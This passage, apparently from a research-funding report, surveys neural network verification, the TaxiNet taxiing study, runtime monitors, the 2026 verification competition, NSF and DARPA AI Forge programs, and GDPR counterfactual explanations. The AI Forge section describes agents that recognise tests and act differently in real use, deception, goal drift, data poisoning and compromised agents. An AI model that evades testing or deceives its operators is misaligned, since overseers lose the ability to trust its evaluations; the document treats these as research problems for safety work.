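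One remedy is to split the input range. If the range of *x* from 0 to 1 is split in half, the same calculation gives [−0.5, 0.5] for each half, and ten equal pieces give [−0.1, 0.1] each. The number of cases grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten pieces for each of ACAS Xu's five inputs make 100,000 cases, and a small color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. For images, verifiers usually split on neurons instead, treating positive and negative inputs to a neuron as separate cases. Thirty neurons whose input could have either sign could still produce about a billion combinations. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) notes that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

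Another remedy is to track where each value came from by using a zonotope, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as a set of values written in terms of shared unknowns. In the example, *x* becomes 0.5 + 0.5*e*, where *e* can be anything from −1 to 1. Both neurons have the same formula, so the difference is exactly 0. The method is less precise if *x* can be negative, because ReLU bends at 0 and a straight-line formula can only approximate the bend. For *x* between −1 and 1, a standard approximation is off by up to 0.25 for each neuron, so the computed range for the difference is [−0.5, 0.5].

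### How the slack builds up in a moving vehicle

A network that steers a vehicle is harder to verify than one that labels a photograph, because each output affects the next input. Suppose that an aircraft starts up to 1 meter to either side of the centerline and must stay within 1.5 meters. At each step, a small network reads the offset *y* and corrects half of it:

correction = 0.5 × ReLU(*y*) − 0.5 × ReLU(−*y*)

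new offset = *y* − correction

The true offset halves at every step. But plain intervals put *y* in [−1, 1] and the correction in [−0.5, 0.5], which give a new offset of up to 1.5 meters. The calculation treats the two numbers as independent, so it includes the case where an aircraft a meter too far to the right steers another half meter to the right. The table shows the largest offset in meters.

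| Step | True value | Plain intervals | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 | 0.06 |

By the second step, plain intervals can no longer prove that the aircraft meets the requirement, and by the tenth they include positions off the runway. The zonotope's bound is also too high, but it shrinks by a quarter at every step, which is enough for a proof. A real aircraft has several interacting state variables and a much larger network, so after enough steps even good methods can produce bounds too loose to prove the requirement.

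Slack also grows from layer to layer within a network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for part of the calculation in three networks and compared the resulting bounds with those from a tighter method. The two sets of bounds were practically identical for the smallest network, which had two layers, but differed by up to 5.6 for the four-layer network and up to 792 for the six-layer network.

### Testing an aircraft that taxis by camera

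Boeing developed TaxiNet, an experimental taxiing system, for the program. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centerline and at what angle it is pointing. A hand-coded controller then steers. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 meters of the line.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) looked for conditions in which TaxiNet failed. Most of them worked at universities in California and two at Boeing, which at first didn't tell the others what images it had trained the network on. The team used VerifAI, a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, for analyzing AI systems through simulation, which Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) had introduced in *VERIFAI*.

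The researchers did more than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds each in a flight simulator, varying the time of day, clouds, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and angle. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 meters from the line, they gave it ten seconds to get within 1.5 meters and required it to stay there for the rest of the run. It succeeded in only 55 percent of runs and left the runway in 9 percent.

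TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning and at a place where another runway crossed the first and interrupted its markings. Its failures on bright afternoons were harder to explain, because it did very well at noon. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow appeared in the images shortly after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the problem disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs with the aircraft's true position given to the controller, which then met the requirement every time, so the fault was in the network and not the steering.

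They next trained new versions of the network on more varied images.

| Version | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Trained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Trained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Trained on extra images of the difficult places | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version did better at the runway intersection but usually still drifted several meters there, and it did worse on most of the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues acknowledge that a failure rate of 14 percent is far too high for a real aircraft, though TaxiNet was only a prototype. The study proved nothing about conditions the researchers did not simulate. They used a precisely stated requirement to direct the testing, which is a more modest use of formal methods than verification, but they found a fault that few people would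 have thought to test for.

### Monitors during use

Design-time tests can't cover every condition, so the program backed them up with a monitor that detects when conditions have changed. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a trial with a small Boeing test aircraft on the ground. When something obscured the camera, the monitor detected it and the aircraft stopped until it could continue safely. The monitor also detected an obstacle, and the aircraft went around it.

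Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* outlines the kind of monitor that Vanderbilt University developed and tried on airport images, driving data and an underwater vehicle. Roughly, a second network learns to compress and rebuild images from normal operation, and it rebuilds unfamiliar images badly. The monitor uses the size of the error as a strangeness score for each new image and compares it with the scores of, say, 1,000 normal images set aside earlier. If only one of them is as strange as the new image, the monitor may raise an alarm.

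At that threshold, about one normal image in 1,000 would also set off the alarm. A camera that takes ten pictures a second would cause a false alarm about every 100 seconds, so a practical monitor has to evaluate several images together. The method also detects unfamiliar images rather than wrong answers, so if the aircraft's shadow is common in the normal images but still causes the steering network to make errors, the monitor will not raise an alarm.

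DARPA reported two other demonstrations at the end of the first phase. HRL Laboratories, a company, put learned software with computer-checked safety proofs on an Army ground vehicle, where it separated the ground from obstacles in laser scans. Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspected structures on the seafloor. DARPA said this vehicle needed much less time and energy than before but published no figures. DARPA also listed VerifAI and Vanderbilt's ALC, a set of tools for designing and checking learned components, among the program's products. Neema said the technology needed "important work" before anyone could use it in real vehicles.

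### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

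The winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team at the University of Illinois. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. The table shows its results on some of the tasks.

| Task | Size of networks (parameters) | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
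| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When researchers first published the ACAS Xu verification problems in 2017, some took days and a few never finished. Three tools now solve all of them within a time limit of about two minutes per problem.

VGG16, with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the competition, but size alone is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. No tool proved any property of the much smaller traffic sign networks. The VGG16 results cover only 18 problems, each about limited changes to one photograph, with some affecting just one pixel, so they do not certify the network as a whole.

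Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. In one set of networks that classify small photographs, the developers allowed changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. The standard-width network classified 84 percent of normal images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could guarantee the answer for 66 percent. With changes of up to 8 levels, the figures for the corresponding network fell to 57 and 35 percent. An accuracy of 57 percent on clear images would be too low for a car's camera, even with a formal guarantee.

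AI coding tools may speed up this research. Researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to build the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months. It solved only 56 fewer problems than the winner, whose developers had worked on their methods for years. Vanderbilt, which had worked on Assured Autonomy, entered two verifiers, NNV and its successor n2v, which finished fifth and eighth.

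Large language models still cannot be formally verified. The transformers in the competition's image recognition task share their basic design but have at most 76,000 parameters, far fewer than a large language model has. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) also points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 30,000 items, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁴ texts of ten items, and a verifier that treats the model as a black box might have to try them all.

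Researchers can verify parts of a language model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the sparse autoencoders and similar networks that researchers use to read a model's internal activity. They found that replacing words with synonyms could completely change the features these networks identified. In their example, a request about growing a pathogen, the features changed from the biological meaning of "culture" to workplace culture, so someone relying on them might have approved the request.

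They then used a verifier to bound the difference between GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and the networks that stand in for parts of it. Training an autoencoder for verification cut the guaranteed error at one layer by about 90 percent. But they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that the feature would survive when words were replaced with synonyms, probably in part because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to such changes. They also had to check each layer separately, using ranges built from sample inputs, because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. The result is early, but it is one of the more direct links between this field and alignment, since a proof about an interpretation would make it harder to miss a model's unintended goals.

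### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the specified property within the specified model of the world. Neema similarly said in the briefing that the validity of existing design methods depends on accurate models and test coverage.

Nobody can list every image that a camera on a taxiing aircraft's wing might take, so for one competition task, researchers replaced the camera with a second neural network. It generates runway images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 problems in this task, but their proofs hold only for images that the generator can produce. If those images never include the aircraft's shadow, the proofs don't cover the fault that Fremont and colleagues found.

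The property can also be too weak. In an object detection task, the network passes if at least one of its boxes still identifies the right object after the image changes, so a detector that also reported a nonexistent pedestrian could pass.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-place tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. Many methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. The organizers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check, which would remove most of the need to trust the verifier.

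The proofs are still valuable despite these problems. An aircraft has physical limits that engineers can state in numbers, and a proof that it will stay within them is better evidence than any number of successful test runs. Writing a formula for what a company wants from an AI agent that handles its complaints is much harder. A developer might prove that the agent never deletes a complaint, but not that it treats customers as the company intended.

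### ANSR, AIQ and CLARA

DARPA's later programs moved away from checking a finished network. In June 2022, the agency issued the call for *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)*. Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic. For example, a network might recognize a vehicle in an image, while written rules determine what to do about it. People can inspect the rules, so less of the system needs a difficult proof. The program also supported research on verification itself, since the 2026 competition report acknowledges funding from ANSR, the Air Force and NSF.

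DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) program followed in 2024. It shifted the focus from the safety of a particular vehicle to what an AI system can do. Its goal is to develop mathematical methods to predict when a system will succeed or fail at a kind of task. Reliable predictions would reduce dependence on test collections that may not resemble real use.

DARPA opened the newest program, CLARA, on February 10, 2026, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts*. DARPA's *CLARA*, the program's web page, criticizes the usual industry practice, which is to "tack" automated reasoning onto a large language model. Automated reasoning software derives conclusions from stated facts and rules, so a person or another program can check each step. If a company adds it only at the end, the language model may still reach most of its conclusions unchecked. CLARA is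 meant to build learning and reasoning together from the start.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* describes the program's two technical areas, one for methods and one for a software library that combines them. Program manager Grosof (2026) told potential applicants in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* that the program is basic research. It begins with a feasibility study, followed by an optional proof of concept, and has no equivalent of Boeing's aircraft at this stage. DARPA (2026) extended the proposal deadline to April 17 and planned to start on June 22, little more than four months after the call, compared with about nine months for Assured Autonomy.

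## US National Science Foundation calls and the AI Forge program

NSF's reviewers judge proposals on scientific merit, but the agency often shares the cost of a program with a partner, who can influence the topic before anyone applies. Its partners for research on fairness, safe learning systems and the control of AI have been a company, two philanthropic funders and the military.

### Fairness in AI

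NSF and Amazon each committed up to $10 million over three years to research on fairness in AI. The topics included bias, explainability and accountability, which were practical problems for Amazon. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had abandoned an experimental hiring tool because it marked down applications from women.

NSF alone chose the winners, so Amazon could not turn down a critic. But Amazon, which had products to sell, had helped choose the subject, and applicants may have avoided questions that would embarrass a sponsor. Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, objected in *Nature* in 2019 that the arrangement still weakened public research as a counterweight to industry-funded research.

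### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The partners in the 2023 program, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, had a different motive. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program, a quarter of what NSF planned to spend, and filed it under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. NSF barred employees of both organizations from taking part in proposals, even as unpaid collaborators.

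The problems NSF named reflect the partners' concern. Besides crashes and wrong predictions, NSF listed "silent failures", in which a system appears to work normally. For example, a model might assign high confidence to its output for an input unlike anything in its training data, or competently pursue the wrong objective. NSF also suggested that researchers might have to reverse-engineer a model to find behavior that no outside test would reveal.

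NSF was also dissatisfied with the usual practice of testing a model by measuring its accuracy on a fixed set of examples. Suppose a car's camera system is tested on 10,000 photographs and gets only ten wrong, but those ten are the only ones that show snow at dusk. Its accuracy is 99.9 percent, even though it failed on every photograph of those conditions. NSF acknowledged that a proof covering all possible inputs might be impossible. It suggested systematically generating test data from realistic but pessimistic conditions, which for the camera system would mean thousands of images of snow at dusk.

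Every proposal had to follow the same line of argument. A team designing an insulin pump with a learned controller, for example, might have written:

1. **Component.** The controller sets the dose, and a learned model suits the task because patients respond differently to insulin.
2. **Safety property.** The patient's blood sugar falls below a dangerous level on no more than one day in 1,000.
3. **Importance.** Very low blood sugar can kill.
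4. **Assumptions.** The glucose sensor is accurate to within 10 percent, and the patient reports every meal.
5. **Measurement.** Software simulates thousands of patients and estimates how often the property fails.
6. **Validation.** The team tests the controller in a real pump and compares the results with the simulation.

NSF would consider the program a success if developers could explain informally why a system was safe to use in unpredictable conditions, then support the explanation with rigorous evidence. This standard is sensible but, like a formal proof, much easier to achieve for a pump than for an AI agent that handles complaints. NSF allowed safety properties established by experiment instead of proof, and it included general-purpose models that others adapt for many uses. Language model projects were therefore eligible, but they were harder to fit to the program's requirements.

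### The first 11 projects

NSF expected to make about nine awards in the first round and made 11, worth $10.9 million in total, an average of just under $1 million each. That left about $9 million of the planned $20 million for proposals due in January 2024. *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* summarizes the first 11 projects, most of which are about machines that act in the physical world.

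| Main subject | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles, power systems and reinforcement learning | 8 | A monitor that intervenes when a robot or self-driving car is about to act unsafely (Princeton); power systems in rare events (Virginia Tech and Berkeley) |
| Generative AI | 2 | Checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT (Harvard); testing whether generated sequences obey safety constraints (UCLA and Illinois) |
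| Unfamiliar data | 1 | Detecting inputs outside the normal range (Wisconsin) |

The two generative AI projects come closest to alignment. Harvard's researchers wanted mathematical assurance that a system will not stray from its intended behavior, and the UCLA summary mentions aligning AI with human values. None of the 11 summaries mentions interpreting a model's internal workings, although NSF had invited such work. Each summary is only a few sentences long, so some projects may include this work.

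The project at Illinois and the University of South Carolina is typical of the majority. It extends Simplex, an established design in control engineering that combines a capable but unproven controller with a simple one proven safe. A monitor lets the capable controller run the machine as long as the simple one could still prevent an accident.

Suppose a drone flies toward a wall at 10 meters per second, and its backup controller can slow it by 5 meters per second every second. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate:

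10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 meters

The monitor must therefore hand over control at least 10 meters from the wall. If wind reduces the braking rate to 4, the distance grows to 12.5 meters, and a monitor that still uses the 10-meter distance will switch too late. The researchers want the system to learn about such changes while it operates. They also want to guarantee a "tube", a region around the planned path that the machine will not leave. If the drone could be up to 1 meter off its path, the monitor would add that meter to the switching distance.

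Simplex is relevant to alignment because it does not depend on the capable controller having the right goal. The backup stops the drone in time whether that controller is making an error or pursuing the wrong goal. With a language model agent, the hard part is deciding when to switch to the backup. An agent is usually easy to stop, but nobody has a formula for how close a series of emails is to causing harm.

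Another project, shared by Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State, uses distributional reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the actions with the best average reward, while the distributional kind also estimates how much the reward could vary. If one driving strategy always earns 10 points, and another earns 12 points in 99 runs out of 100 but loses 150 in the last, the second has the higher average:

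(99 × 12 − 150) ÷ 100 = 10.38

A learner that compares only average outcomes will choose the second strategy, which crashes once every 100 runs, while one that estimates the full range of outcomes can avoid it.

The required proposal format probably helps explain why robots and control systems dominated, since control engineers already write down safety properties and assumptions. Timing may also have mattered, because few professors had an established research program on the safety of language models. NSF issued the call only three months after ChatGPT's release, and applicants had another three months to submit proposals. Without the rejected proposals, it is impossible to tell whether reviewers preferred control projects or received more of them.

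The philanthropic partners helped add unintended objectives and reverse-engineering as topics in a federal call. But most of the first round supported a community that already worked on safe control, which limited what the partners got for their money.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

NSF supported interpretability more directly by paying for shared equipment. In 2024 it awarded Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a computing service for experiments on the internals of large language models. David Bau, who helped develop network dissection at MIT, leads the project.

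Companies that sell access to their models usually let customers see only the outputs. Researchers can download open-weight models and inspect them, but few universities have the hardware to run the largest ones. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has a version with 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 11 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

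The service keeps such models running on its own computers. A researcher writes a short program on a laptop that specifies which internal values to record or change. The service receives the program, runs the model with those changes, and sends back the results. For example, the researcher could turn off one group of neurons and see whether the model still correctly names the capital of France. Many researchers can share one copy of the model, which spreads the cost.

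A service like this may help alignment research more than another single project would, because any group can use it to test its own hypotheses. But it works only with open-weight models, so researchers cannot use it to examine the strongest commercial systems.

### Grant terminations and budgets

In April 2025, NSF began canceling grants that did not fit its new priorities, including many on diversity and misinformation. By that summer, it had canceled more than 1,500. Diversity and misinformation are closer to fairness research than to work on safe vehicles, so the direct effect on robustness and assurance research was probably small.

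Some researchers lost funding for reasons unrelated to their subject. In July 2025, during a dispute over alleged antisemitism on campus, NSF suspended about 300 grants at UCLA, which led one of the first 11 safe-systems projects. A federal judge ordered NSF to restore the grants the following month.

The White House asked Congress to cut NSF's budget for fiscal 2026 by 57 percent, to $3.9 billion. Congress approved $8.75 billion, close to the previous level. The steep fall in the number of awards is a larger change for new research, and it happened partly because NSF now pays most grants in full at the start. A four-year, $1 million grant paid in equal annual installments would need $250,000 in the first year. Paid in full at the start, it needs the whole $1 million, so the same first-year budget starts a quarter as many projects.

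NSF has archived the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call, which had only two deadlines. NSF plans to issue fewer, broader calls, which makes a direct successor less likely. Its main new commitment to this kind of research is therefore a program it shares with the military.

### From the AI Action Plan to AI Forge

A proposal in *Emerging Technology*, a collection of policy ideas from the think tank Federation of American Scientists, urged the White House science office and NSF to make AI assurance and security priorities in the government's forthcoming AI Action Plan. The plan, which the White House published in July 2025, called for a DARPA-led program on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness", in collaboration with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

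CAISI is part of NIST, the agency that ran the TrojAI tests, and is the government's main contact for AI companies that want their systems tested. Its work includes testing models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks and looking for backdoors in foreign systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center was renamed after a September 2026 executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order did not change the research, so "SI systems" on the center's website means ordinary AI systems.

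In January 2026, the program's organizers held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on a list of research problems, which DARPA published on June 1 as the AI Forge guide. DARPA also drew on conversations with the people who wrote the AI Action Plan. Its account of the workshop mentions companies and government officials but no university researchers, although universities will do the work.

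DARPA justifies the program by arguing that companies neglect these problems because there is no immediate commercial payoff. This is more convincing for some problems than for others. Few companies need an agent that can work with secret and unclassified files without mixing them up, but every company that sells agents needs to know whether they behave differently during tests. The participation of eight AI companies also suggests that they found at least some of the topics useful.

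AI Forge's official purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. DARPA expects to do this through "pre-competitive" research, which rival companies can share before they develop competing products. In the National Science Foundation's *NSF and DARPA release new report and RFI*, NSF official Erwin Gianchandani similarly emphasized advances in AI capabilities for national security. Open Philanthropy had funded safety research because it worried about advanced AI, whereas AI Forge's sponsors want to remove obstacles to using it. Both motives can lead to the same experiment.

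### The 15 challenges

The guide contains three groups of five challenges, which DARPA calls research thrusts.

| Interpretability | Control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Find which internal mechanisms cause a decision | Build models that follow people's intent and ask for help when unsure | Withstand poisoned training data |
| Trace failures that build up over many steps, without access to the model's internals | Keep records of where a system's parts came from | Defend against attackers who adapt |
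| Automate explanations and check that they are true | Limit what an agent can do | Keep a group of agents working when some are compromised |
| Explain an agent's plans and actions | Correct an agent while it is working | Protect systems that keep learning during use |
| Evaluate AI-generated science that exceeds human expertise | Develop tests that predict how an agent will behave in real use | Create common measures of robustness |

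DARPA complains that many interpretability methods show only that a feature of the input or the model is associated with a decision, and it wants evidence of causes. Suppose a model labels a satellite photograph "missile launcher" while a group of neurons that detects large wheels is active. The neurons might have influenced the answer, or they might just happen to respond to the same photographs. To find out, a researcher can suppress them and run the model again. If the label changes to "building", the neurons helped cause the original answer. Network dissection could name such neurons but could not show whether they influenced the answer.

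The second challenge requires causal evidence when nobody can look inside the model. For example, an agent that orders supplies for a base might misread "12 boxes" as "12 items" in March and cause serious shortages by June. Investigators could replay the agent's work with the original message and with a clearer one. If shortages occur in 80 of 100 replays with the original and five of 100 with the clearer version, the message was an important cause. This requires detailed records, so DARPA asks for tools that keep verifiable ones.

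The challenge on AI-generated science raises the question of how people can supervise work they cannot fully check, which is central to alignment research. Researchers and DARPA both call this scalable oversight. One option is to have other AI systems review the work, but then someone has to test those systems. DARPA includes AI research among the fields to study, so the results could help people check the work of systems that build other AI systems.

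DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". AI safety researchers usually use the term more narrowly, for precautions that limit the harm an AI system can do even if it has the wrong goals. DARPA's definition includes those precautions but is close to a definition of alignment.

The first control challenge includes goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization, which DARPA describes as failures of intent, distinct from ordinary software bugs. DARPA wants models that recognize the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high. In the third challenge, it tells researchers to assume that an agent may not be trustworthy, because its learned goals could differ from its operator's.

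The fifth control challenge covers models that can detect when they are being tested. If an agent passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about three in 1,000. But this assumes the agent behaves the same way in real use. An agent that recognizes tests could pass all of them and still fail regularly afterward, and more tests of the same kind would not help. DARPA asks for tests that change over time, disrupt the agent's surroundings unexpectedly, and check for deception and "goal drift".

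Throughout this part of the guide, the standard for success is what the operator wants, so a system that faithfully carries out a harmful order would meet it. DARPA also repeatedly asks for safeguards that do not slow or disrupt the mission, which may rule out some of the safest options.

The first challenge, adversarial robustness, starts from the finding that an attacker may need to poison only a small, fixed number of files, however large the collection. If 200 files are enough, they are 0.02 percent of a collection of one million files and 0.00002 percent of one billion. Collecting more clean data therefore does not weaken the attack. Like IARPA, DARPA doubts that anyone can check data on this scale, so it wants training methods that limit how much any suspect part of the data can affect the model.

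Two other challenges concern attackers who use AI. An automated attacker can probe a system thousands of times per second and learn from each response. A compromised agent can feed false information to the other agents it works with.

In its challenge on systems that keep learning, DARPA "takes the position" that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, because periodic retraining may be too slow in a war. That premise is debatable because continual learning gives an attacker a permanent way to influence the model. It also weakens earlier safety evidence, since the system in use is no longer exactly the one that evaluators tested. DARPA did not ask whether some systems should not learn during use, although a researcher might reasonably conclude that they should not.

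### How AI Forge chooses projects

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information, gave universities three weeks in June to describe their expertise. It offered projects of up to a year with budgets from $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards likely each year. Nearly 130 universities replied, which DARPA called evidence of "urgent, nationwide demand". But replying did not commit a university to anything and was a way to get onto the government's list, so the number mainly shows that universities wanted the money.

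Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the forum through which universities, companies and agencies work together. It passes universities' abstracts to the governing council and negotiates subcontracts with the teams the council selects after a pitch day. The teams demonstrate their results to the council at the end of their projects. NSF's outside reviewers have no stated role in this process, so its partners have more influence over the awards than Amazon had in the fairness program.

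The rules on GovSignals' website for the program favor universities that can organize quickly:

- A university's single abstract may be no longer than five pages. At a large university, the interpretability and robustness groups may have to compete with each other before the government sees either idea.
- The lead researcher must spend at least 20 percent of their time on the project.
- Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take part, even as technical leads, but need approval before the pitch stage.
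- Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source license, so other researchers and companies can use them.

The first round's cap of $1.5 million was also the maximum for a Safe Learning-Enabled Systems project, which could last four years, so an AI Forge team funded at the cap can spend four times as much per year. Short, concentrated funding suits an experiment that needs several experienced researchers right away. It is less suitable for training doctoral students, who usually need about five years, or for a theoretical problem with no obvious result to demonstrate after 12 months.

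AI Forge also promises access to frontier models and computing power. In the first round, teams had to estimate how many cloud computing or model credits they would need. Credits let teams study a model's behavior, but interpretability research often requires access to its weights or internal activity. Unless companies provide that access, university teams will have to do much of this work on open-weight models.

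In return, DARPA offers companies help from university researchers, more credibility in national security and a chance to shape the methods for verifying future AI systems. A company that helps develop those methods will know which tests its own models can pass and could favor easy ones. Publishing the results openly reduces this risk because outsiders can check whether a test is too easy.

After DARPA closed the first round, the program's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. Some winners may still have been negotiating their subcontracts.

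### A new list for the second round

DARPA planned to revise the challenges every six months. The new list in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* has nine challenges instead of 15 and adds assurance as a fourth thrust. Checking scientific work that exceeds human expertise has moved from interpretability to assurance. Poisoned training data and groups of agents no longer have separate challenges, though the broader challenges on adaptive attackers and recovery from a compromise may cover them.

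The most notable addition is a challenge on controlling autonomous research and development. The first guide discussed AI scientists mainly as an evaluation problem and briefly mentioned containing one that goes "rogue". The new list has a separate problem on control over automated research, which covers how people can keep effective authority over agents as automated capabilities grow.

Frequently revising its list of priorities lets the program keep up with AI far better than a four-year plan could. But a team that loses in one round can submit a revised idea only if it fits the next list. Projects last 12 months and a new list comes out about every six months, so the priorities could change twice before a winning team finishes.

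## Trustworthy AI funding in Europe, Britain and China

In the European Union, much of the demand for explainable and robust AI comes from law. European law is mostly concerned with people affected by automated decisions, such as loan applicants, whereas DARPA designed its Explainable AI program for the operators of AI systems.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision that software makes alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A bank may still automate loan decisions if, for example, the applicant consents, but the applicant can then ask for a human to intervene and contest the result.

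Only Recital 71, not Article 22, mentions explanations. It lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding. Articles 13 to 15, which are binding, require companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. That could mean an account of one person's case or just a general description of the system.

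Legal scholars disagreed about whether the law created a right to explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that it would. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it did not, and Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that the phrase "meaningful information" was enough to establish that right.

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) still held that companies had no legal duty to explain individual decisions, but argued that they should anyway. They proposed a kind of explanation that does not require a company to reveal its model or a customer to understand it. A British research council paid for the work through the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science.

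### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation shows a person what would have led to a different decision. In the researchers' example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and says it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. The applicant learns nothing about how the model works, but can check the figure, dispute it or try to earn more.

The method looks for the smallest such change. It starts with the applicant's data *x* and searches for altered data *x′* that solve this problem:

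minimize over x′, maximize over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here *f* is the model and *y′* is the score the applicant needs. The squared term measures how far the score for the altered data, *x′*, is from *y′*, and *d* measures how far the altered data are from the real data. In practice, the computer solves for *x′* with a small λ, then raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target.

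The distance *d* adds up the changes to all the features, after dividing each by how much that feature usually varies:

d(x, x′) = |x₁ − x′₁| ÷ MAD₁ + |x₂ − x′₂| ÷ MAD₂ + …

MAD is the median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical person in the data is from the middle value. Without this adjustment, one pound of income would count as much as one year of age. The formula also tends to change one or two features a lot instead of all of them slightly, which keeps the explanation short.

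Suppose a bank gives one point for every £1,000 of income and 1.5 points for every year of age, subtracts 2.5 points for every £1,000 of card debt, and lends to anyone with at least 75 points. An applicant aged 30 earns £30,000 and owes £6,000, so she has 30 + 45 − 15 = 60 points. The MAD is £10,000 for income, £2,000 for debt and ten years for age.

If only her income can change, a λ of 0.01 gives an answer of £40,000, which is still five points short. Raising λ to 0.1 gives £44,500, and raising it to 1 gives £44,950, very close to the £45,000 she needs. But other changes would also bring her to exactly 75 points:

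| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Age from 30 to 40 | 10 ÷ 10 = 1 |
| Income from £30,000 to £45,000 | 15,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1.5 |
| Income to £40,000 and debt to £4,000 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Debt from £6,000 to zero | 6,000 ÷ 2,000 = 3 |

The change in age is the smallest, so the method's explanation would be that she would have got the loan if she had been 40. This is accurate, but she can't act on it. Paying off the debt may be the most practical option, but it has the largest distance.

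Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that many counterfactuals exist for each decision and that a person may be unable to act on the closest one. They suggest giving people several varied explanations. But the bank would still choose which ones to show, and it might prefer to mention income rather than age if its use of age were legally doubtful.

The formula also leaves out links between features. To earn £15,000 more, the applicant might have to borrow money for a degree, and the debt would lower her score. Wachter and colleagues omitted these links deliberately, because an accurate model of causes is hard to build and even harder to explain to a customer.

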